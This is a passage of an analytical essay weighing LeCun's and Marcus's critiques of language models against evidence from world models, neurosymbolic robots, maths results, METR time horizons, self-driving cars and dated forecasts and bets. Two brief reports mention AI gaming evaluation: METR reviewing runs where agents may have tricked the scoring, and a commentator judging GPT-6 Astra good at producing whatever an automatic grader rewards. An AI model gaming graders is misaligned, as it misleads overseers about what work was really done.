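Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's claim that generating pixels is the wrong way to plan. They adapted Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator with seven billion parameters, to control the same robot arm. With Cosmos, the arm reached a target position in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed an object, while with V-JEPA 2 it placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. Cosmos also needed four minutes to choose each movement, or 72 minutes for an attempt of 18 movements. V-JEPA 2 needed about five minutes per attempt.

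This is good evidence that planning with a video generator was impractical on one graphics card in 2025, but weaker evidence that the approach can't work. Because Cosmos was slow, the researchers used it to evaluate only 80 movements at a time instead of 800. They also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so nobody had yet worked out how to do it well.

Other generators have handled much longer tasks than any JEPA described here. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a model called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft. Its internal representation has to contain enough detail to reconstruct the picture, a requirement LeCun's design drops. An agent then practised inside the model's predictions, without access to the real game. When tested in the real game, it mined a diamond in fewer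 than 1% of attempts, but the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and nobody gave the agent pictures of the intermediate stages.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a user move around in it in real time. The world stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has had an agent pursue goals inside such worlds, though the public evidence is mostly demonstrations. World Labs says its Atlas model can turn ordinary video into simulations for training robots. These systems could help even a company that agrees with LeCun, because a robot can practise in a generated world and then act without generating any video.

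Video generators can also solve some problems that nobody trained them for. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and had it generate an eight-second video of the solution. Veo 3 found a path through 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. But a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it. The researchers say that the language model probably supplied some of the solutions, and they treat it and the generator as a single system.

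Predicting pixels can therefore produce a model that supports some planning. LeCun may still be right about how much computation it takes, but that matters more for a robot that has to react quickly than for a company that can generate its training worlds overnight.

### The Tufts robot and its planner

Marcus's favourite recent evidence is a Tufts University study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026). In it, a simulated robot arm plays the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, controlled by either a neurosymbolic hybrid or π0, an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements.

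With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best version of π0. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not trained on, it succeeded 78% of the time and π0 always failed. The hybrid had learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and had never seen anyone solve the puzzle, while π0 had trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions. Marcus is right that this is the kind of generalisation he expects from symbols, because the hybrid combined moves it knew into sequences it had never seen.

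But the hybrid also started with a lot of structure:

- People labelled the transitions between states in the demonstrations, and a logic program worked out the rules of the puzzle from those labels.
- A separately trained detector found the position of each block.
- The user specified the start and the goal, and software translated them into symbols.
- A conventional planner, which already knew how to search for a sequence of moves, worked out the solution.

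Nobody wrote the rules of the Tower of Hanoi by hand, which is an advance on the expert systems of the 1980s. But the design assumes that a task consists of distinct states and moves, as this puzzle does. The states would be much harder to label in a task like bathing a toddler.

The study supports Apple's work on reasoning models less than Marcus suggested when he wrote that it "very much vindicates" that work. Duggan and colleagues tested two versions of π0. One received only the command to play the game, and the other received a correct plan, one step at a time. Both versions failed with four blocks, and neither exceeded 34% with three. Since π0 did poorly even with a correct plan, much of its trouble must have been in picking up and placing the blocks, which Apple's models didn't have to do.

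The puzzle takes seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If a system completes seven moves 34% of the time and is equally likely to fail at each move, it will complete 15 about 10% of the time. The extra moves therefore account for most of π0's drop.

The study attracted attention mainly for its energy figures. SciTechDaily's *100x Less Power* reports that the hybrid trained in 34 minutes and used 1% as much energy as π0 in training and 5% as much when running. Matthias Scheutz, who leads the laboratory, explains in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules reduce trial and error, which makes sense for this puzzle. SciTechDaily connects the result to the electricity use of all data centres, which is a large extrapolation from one simulated puzzle on one graphics card.

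### Other robots, with and without symbols

A hybrid has also saved energy on a real robot, though less. *SkipVLA* (2026) hands parts of a movement to a conventional planner and uses the neural network for the rest. In three pick-and-place tasks, with 20 trials each, it succeeded more often than either of two newer VLAs alone, and it cut energy use by 29% with one and 52% with the other.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a symbolic search in simulated homes. The vision-language model looks for a few relevant facts, such as where the cup is, and the search finds a sequence of actions. The combination succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. A small vision-language model with the search was more reliable than a much larger one working alone. The search uses an explicit model of what each action does, which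 is easier to provide for a simulated home than for a real one.

VLAs have also improved without symbols. In March, *NS-VLA* (2026) reported that a neurosymbolic design succeeded 57.9% of the time on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages, once the first step was complete. Two ordinary VLAs scored 25.0% and 40.9%. In September, *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise an ordinary VLA's success on LIBERO-Long from 17.3% to 97.6%. The two papers measure success differently, but the second shows that a low score before reinforcement learning is weak evidence of what the same kind of network can do afterwards.

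Duggan and colleagues did not give π0 that kind of training. To find out whether the hybrid's advantage would last, researchers would have to let a VLA practise with three blocks and then test it with four. LIBERO-Long isn't a suitable test for this, because its tasks usually have about two stages and the network practises the same tasks it is tested on.

### What the mathematics olympiads show about symbols

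Mathematics allows a better comparison because formal and informal systems have attempted the same kind of advanced problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, reaching the silver-medal standard and falling one point short of gold. After people had translated the problems into formal language, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

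A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's own graders marked Gemini's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Harmonic, a company that uses Lean, also reported solving five problems.

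The 2025 results show that a language model can find such proofs without a separate symbolic engine. This is evidence against Belle and Marcus's claim that reliable logical reasoning needs a solver separate from the language model. But the results don't fully test reliability, since they come from two systems that both failed on the sixth problem.

Symbolic engines can find proofs as well as check them, at least in geometry. In 2024, Trieu Trinh and colleagues measured what each part of the original AlphaGeometry contributed on 30 Olympiad problems. The symbolic engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and lines, and 25 with the trained language model. The engine found about half of the proofs without any suggestions from the language model.

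Symbols can also help during training. AlphaProof improved by attempting millions of problems while Lean checked its proofs. Google and OpenAI have not published enough about their 2025 systems to show whether formal proofs were used to train them. If so, symbols may have helped produce systems that did not need them during the contest.

The case for symbolic methods is strongest in checking proofs, because a person reading a proof in English may miss a mistake. Automatic verification becomes more valuable as language models start to produce research mathematics. But a language model can call a proof checker as a tool, so the checker's usefulness is no reason to expect a different paradigm.

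### Scale and what it leaves open

No alternative has matched the range of tasks that language models can do. V-JEPA 2 can guide a robot arm towards a goal shown in a photograph, and the Tufts hybrid can solve a puzzle with blocks, but neither can write a program, draft a contract or explain a joke. Several of the best results also depend on a language model. For instance, Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video encoder to one so that it could answer questions about videos.

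The alternatives have also been trained with far less computation. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their largest encoder at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor. They used a schedule that cut this to about seven years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, took about 3,500 processor-years on faster chips.

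Investors have begun to fund world models. They valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before its first funding round, and World Labs has raised about a billion dollars, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Both sums are far smaller than what Marcus calls the trillion-dollar bet on present methods. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI startup, can't release a product in three months.

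LeCun's supporters can fairly say that his approach has not yet been tested at scale. GPT-1 was narrow too, and the method's broader abilities appeared only in much larger models. But many ideas look promising in small experiments and then stop improving, and companies may have invested less in the alternatives to language models because they expected less from them. The lack of a broad alternative is therefore weak evidence that none will work, but we can't infer from the low investment that more money would produce one.

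The scaling results so far are inconclusive. Increasing V-JEPA 2's training set from two million to 22 million videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and more than tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5. The scores were already above 84%, which left little room for larger gains. The robot results cover only one model size, so they don't show whether a bigger model would plan better.

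A more useful experiment would repeat the robot tasks with models of several sizes and no intermediate photographs. If larger models completed steadily longer tasks, LeCun would have the kind of evidence that persuaded companies to build large language models. The equivalent evidence for Marcus would be a hybrid system that worked out its own symbols in an unfamiliar kitchen where nobody had labelled the states in advance.

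## What deployed systems do and fail to do

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video or industrial sensor readings. His examples, reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), were that there are still no level-five self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that machines can't do what a ten-year-old or even a cat can do. Marcus instead separates what the models can and can't do by whether a computer can check the work. Deployed systems test both ideas more directly than puzzles do, because they include all the tools, memory and extra training their developers could add.

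### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of how much work an agent can complete by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
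2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the agent may have tricked the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

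| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
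| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The first five values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These numbers depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's older, smaller set, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

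Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from uneven task difficulty rather than faster progress in AI, which is another reason to be careful with the fastest rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than short ones. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through that easier range in the period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

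METR warns that its January tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a time horizon, the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

In November 2026 METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

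### What a 50% bar leaves out

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that a 50% bar is arbitrary and says little about reliability. METR's own curve gives an idea of how much it can leave out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, a quarter of the 16 hours at 50%. A ratio of one quarter corresponds to β = 1, and the rest of the curve then follows:

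| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the extrapolation suggests that an agent with a headline figure of two working days is 99% reliable only on tasks that take minutes.

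An agent can still be reliable on some tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent always completes can rely on it for those. Reliability also matters less when failures are easy to detect and undo. A programmer can test a bug fix and discard it if it fails, but 5,000 wrong invoices are harder for a company to take back.

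The 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, so unreliability has delayed progress without stopping it. If horizons double every four months and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it trails by two doublings, or eight months. On the curve above, 99% reliability would trail by a little over two years. That delay would lengthen a timeline substantially, but by much less than the decade or more that Marcus expects the missing breakthroughs to take. Both estimates of the lag assume that the trend continues.

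### A company's own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

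Much of the apparent gap between a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours and a horizon of a work week comes from timing different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and by some estimates an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's newcomer 40 hours may therefore take an OpenAI researcher four, which would explain nearly all of the gap at a 50% success rate.

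It wouldn't explain the gap at 80%. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes his own allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October percentages, assuming typical lengths of three and six hours, gives a similar 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. Two data points can't settle much, but they suggest that agents fail on short, ordinary tasks far more often than METR's tests indicate. This is the best evidence for Marcus's complaint about reliability.

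Evidence also supports Marcus's distinction between checkable work and other work. METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs tests on it. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

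The newest models have not closed this gap. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes OpenAI's November 2026 release as very good at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing whatever an automatic grader will reward. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative.

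Where a software task is well specified and someone can check the result, then, the record counts against reading (b), the claim that language models with training, tools and memory won't be enough. For work that depends on judgement, (b) is still open. The same record is compatible with reading (a), because none of these agents relies on text pretraining alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough idea of what written reasoning adds. It tested Astra without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose, because the tasks differ from METR's and Astra solved nearly all of them. But using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

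### Mathematics, with and without a checker

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A program checks only the final answers, so a model can get credit without a valid proof. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems.

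Testing systems on open problems avoids the worry about access to the answers, provided the problems really are open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, and Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers with solutions he didn't know about. Three months later, GPT-5.2 and a system from Harmonic produced a proof for problem 728, which the proof checker Lean verified. Lean can show that a proof is correct, but someone still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

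On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with Lean proofs, which anyone can check. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to read them. Until they have, the total of 722 is a poor measure of how much the model has discovered.

The most important result came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Because the zeta function encodes the prime numbers, this would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim such proofs every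 year and nearly all are wrong. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper.

A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the initiative behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, some of them written in other programming languages. The code of a formal proof can run without errors even if it proves a slightly different theorem or assumes its own conclusion. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a researcher named Sutherland checked for both faults. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorem was the one defined in Mathlib, and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

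Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it well. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics it uses. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

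Nobody outside Anthropic has verified how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports one specific contribution that he credits to Claude, which is the length to use for a chain of "theta lifts", one of the tools in the argument. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had recently gone public, and his announcement didn't name the version of Claude he used.

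Even on a cautious view of Claude's share, this is strong evidence against reading (b) within mathematics. When Chen and his colleagues argued in February that language models were already generally intelligent, they did not claim that the models made revolutionary discoveries, and a proof of this theorem is hard to describe as anything less. Claude and a mathematician found the proof and Lean checked it, so Marcus can credit a symbolic system with the checking but not with the discovery. We can't infer that language models will make discoveries as readily in fields without such a checker.

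AI research is a field of that kind, since no program can decide whether a paper has asked a good question and answered it convincingly. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The test covered only two papers, and newer models might do better. Still, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people remain in charge of research at Anthropic, even though METR attributes much of the recent speed-up there to AI assistance.

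### Driverless taxis and household robots

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At level 4, the car needs no human driver but works only within limits its maker sets, such as certain cities, roads or weather. At level 5, the car can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. A car that could handle every road except a few mountain tracks would still be level 4.

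LeCun is right that level 5 self-driving doesn't exist, but by choosing that standard he leaves out how well level 4 works. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places.

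These cars' failures also fit the sceptics' account. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and these piled up. Waymo had prepared for a single dark traffic light but not for hundreds at once.

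LeCun's comparison with a 17-year-old still holds for how quickly a system learns. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, and Waymo's cars had covered more than 200,000 times that distance. The teenager has also spent years watching the world before the first lesson, but that is close to LeCun's point. Progress in driving has also been slow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with every few months for software and mathematics.

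Robots for the home are much further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person controlled it remotely for every chore, and putting three things in a dishwasher took five minutes. That April, the start-up Physical Intelligence had shown a more independent system, π0.5, which could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It still had trouble with things like unfamiliar drawer handles.

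Four-legged robots can already climb over rubble and jump across gaps, using neural networks trained in simulation. But a cat can also plan a route to the top of an unfamiliar cupboard and adjust if the first jump goes wrong. LeCun's comparison with a cat is still fair for that combination of planning and movement, though nobody has turned it into a test for robots.

Many of the most capable robot systems contain parts of language models, so "completely useless" goes too far. The robot model π0.5 was built on PaliGemma, a Google model that takes pictures and text, and Google's own robot models are based on Gemini. In December 2025 Waymo described a design in which one network processes sensor data quickly, while a vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A model can learn from the web that dirty plates go in the sink, but not how hard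 a gripper should squeeze a wet plate, so developers also train it on recordings of robots at work.

The evidence from robots and cars thus clearly supports reading (a), since no robot or car has learned its job from text alone. It is also the best remaining evidence for reading (b), at least if general intelligence includes running an unfamiliar home. But language models do contribute to these systems, which weakens the case for (b), and slow progress so far could reflect a shortage of robot data as much as a flaw in the approach. The evidence doesn't support reading (c), which rules out anything based on the transformer, because π0.5 and Google's robot models are transformers.

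A direct comparison with LeCun's alternative may take some time. He told the audience in Paris that AMI Labs' intended applications include industrial process control, power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing. If the company starts there, the first robot that can clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar home may well come from a competitor that builds on language models.

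## Dated predictions and bets on both sides

LeCun and Marcus have both predicted that language models would never do certain things, or would not do them by a certain date. People who expect language models to lead to AGI have made just as many predictions about what would happen soon. Where a prediction was specific enough to check, its outcome is some evidence of how far to trust the same person's forecasts now.

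### LeCun on tables and videos

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn the obvious fact that pushing a table moves the objects on it, because "that information is just not present in any text." In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner listed this among the sceptics' failed predictions, because GPT-4 easily handled such questions about a year after the interview.

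LeCun's usual defence is that developers train their models on the questions people are known to ask. That may be true of an example he publicised himself. But he had claimed that text did not contain the information at all, and a model that learned the answer from written corrections would still have learned it from text.

In February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, LeCun said researchers did not know how to make the method that succeeds with text work for video. Within days, OpenAI announced Sora, which generated realistic videos up to a minute long from written descriptions. LeCun replied on X that "a video generation system merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". A robot has the harder task of predicting the few things that could really happen after a particular action.

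He had already drawn this distinction before Sora, in his 2022 paper, which argued against predicting pixels. His remark was wrong about what video generators could do, but Sora didn't refute his view of how machines should plan. In both cases his general position survived, but his example of what current methods couldn't do was out of date within about a year. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to his claims that language models will never do some particular thing.

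### Marcus and the wall

Marcus's best-known prediction is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In it, he wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March, so deep learning did not hit a wall in 2022 in the sense most readers would have understood.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, objected to the essay on a podcast that June. According to Techlife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, he said critics should list the things deep learning can't do, and that it would have done them in five years, which means by June 2027. Marcus published a list of five tasks the same week as the podcast. One of them, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, is still well beyond any robot on sale.

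In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus defended the essay by saying he had predicted that "pure scaling" would eventually run out. He said comments from industry insiders in November and December 2024 seemed to confirm this. He added that the weaknesses he had pointed out, such as unreliable facts and reasoning, remained.

This defence replaces a claim about 2022 with one about an unspecified later date. Pure scaling did begin to yield less, and companies turned to reinforcement learning, which supports reading (a), the claim about text pretraining alone. But GPT-4, which was largely a product of scaling, came out between Marcus's 2022 claim and that shift. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critic's post from early 2025, counts the newer reasoning models as language models too, and on that definition the wall Marcus described has not stopped language models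 so far.

### His yearly lists

Marcus also publishes predictions for each year. In March 2024 he made seven, including that there would be seven to ten GPT-4-level models, no massive advance, no robust solution to hallucinations and only modest corporate adoption. At the end of the year he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum.

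A critic whom Marcus had asked to check the seven predictions gave him 3.25 points. They disagreed most over "no massive advance", which Marcus had said meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, although many people had expected it. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and the critic considered them a massive advance. Marcus called the grading uncharitable and said he deserved credit for giving an explicit criterion. He does deserve credit for the GPT-5 prediction, but "no massive advance" is a poor description of 2024.

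Marcus's list for 2025 had 25 predictions at three levels of confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. He was right that AGI would not arrive and that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. No agents comparable to those for programming appeared for other kinds of work.

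However, about half of the 17 predictions concern business, law or employment, such as whether copyright lawsuits would continue, so we can learn little about the technology from them. His riskier predictions were less successful. He predicted with medium confidence that the major AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

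Marcus predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. For 2026, he also predicted home robots that were "all demo and very little product" and more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI. AMI Labs' billion dollars in funding suggests that the last has happened. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, but in September Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined it, so their statements can't show that Marcus's prediction of no AGI failed.

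### The offer to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive. He listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond its literal text.
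- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing together existing libraries.
- Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do them, because three separate systems would not be general. This follows from the meaning of AGI, but he added it two years later, which shows how hard it is to write complete terms in advance.

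Other experts raised the stake to $500,000 within days, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk never answered, so there was no bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they are right, Musk would probably have won.

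### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. On 30 December 2024 they settled on ten tasks and published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

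Brundage should have been at least 91% confident of winning, because he was risking ten dollars for every dollar he could gain. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result affects only who chooses the charities. Marcus also asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds.

A panel of judges agreed on by both sides will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A system may be tailored to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The tasks involve no robotics, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to that field.

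No judge has ruled on any of the tasks, and the deadline is a year away. The statuses below are therefore estimates based on public evidence up to December 2026.

| Task | Status, with no ruling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about it | Unclear | In late 2024 Marcus rated models well below an average viewer |
| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond the literal text | Probably close | In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave 99% to a similar achievement before 2030 |
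| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear | OpenAI's internal test put GPT-6 Astra's rate of made-up answers at 4.2% |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably close | Astra mastered the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simpler than most commercial ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear | Software can look up citations, but persuasiveness is a matter of judgement |
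| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unclear | Agents can write long programs, but work that looks finished can contain mistakes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown | No widely accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown | No widely accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Partly shown | Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but a mathematician steered the work |
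| Turn proofs from the literature into a form software can check | Probably close | Models write long formal proofs, but the agreed test covers 20 papers from different areas and allows no failures |

The last task has probably advanced the most. OpenAI said in September that Astra had formalised and verified a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though a more capable internal model had found the proof. AGI Society uses the case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several, and the judges will have to consider this too.

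Brundage can fail at most two tasks. If those are the books and the screenplays, he has to win all of the other eight. With an 80% chance at each, he would succeed 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time if the tasks were independent. They aren't, since a better model would probably improve on most of them, so his odds would be higher than that. Metaculus forecasters also gave him a 17% chance in January 2025 and had lowered it to 14.5% by October, according to Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, but those forecasts predate Astra and the Riemann proof.

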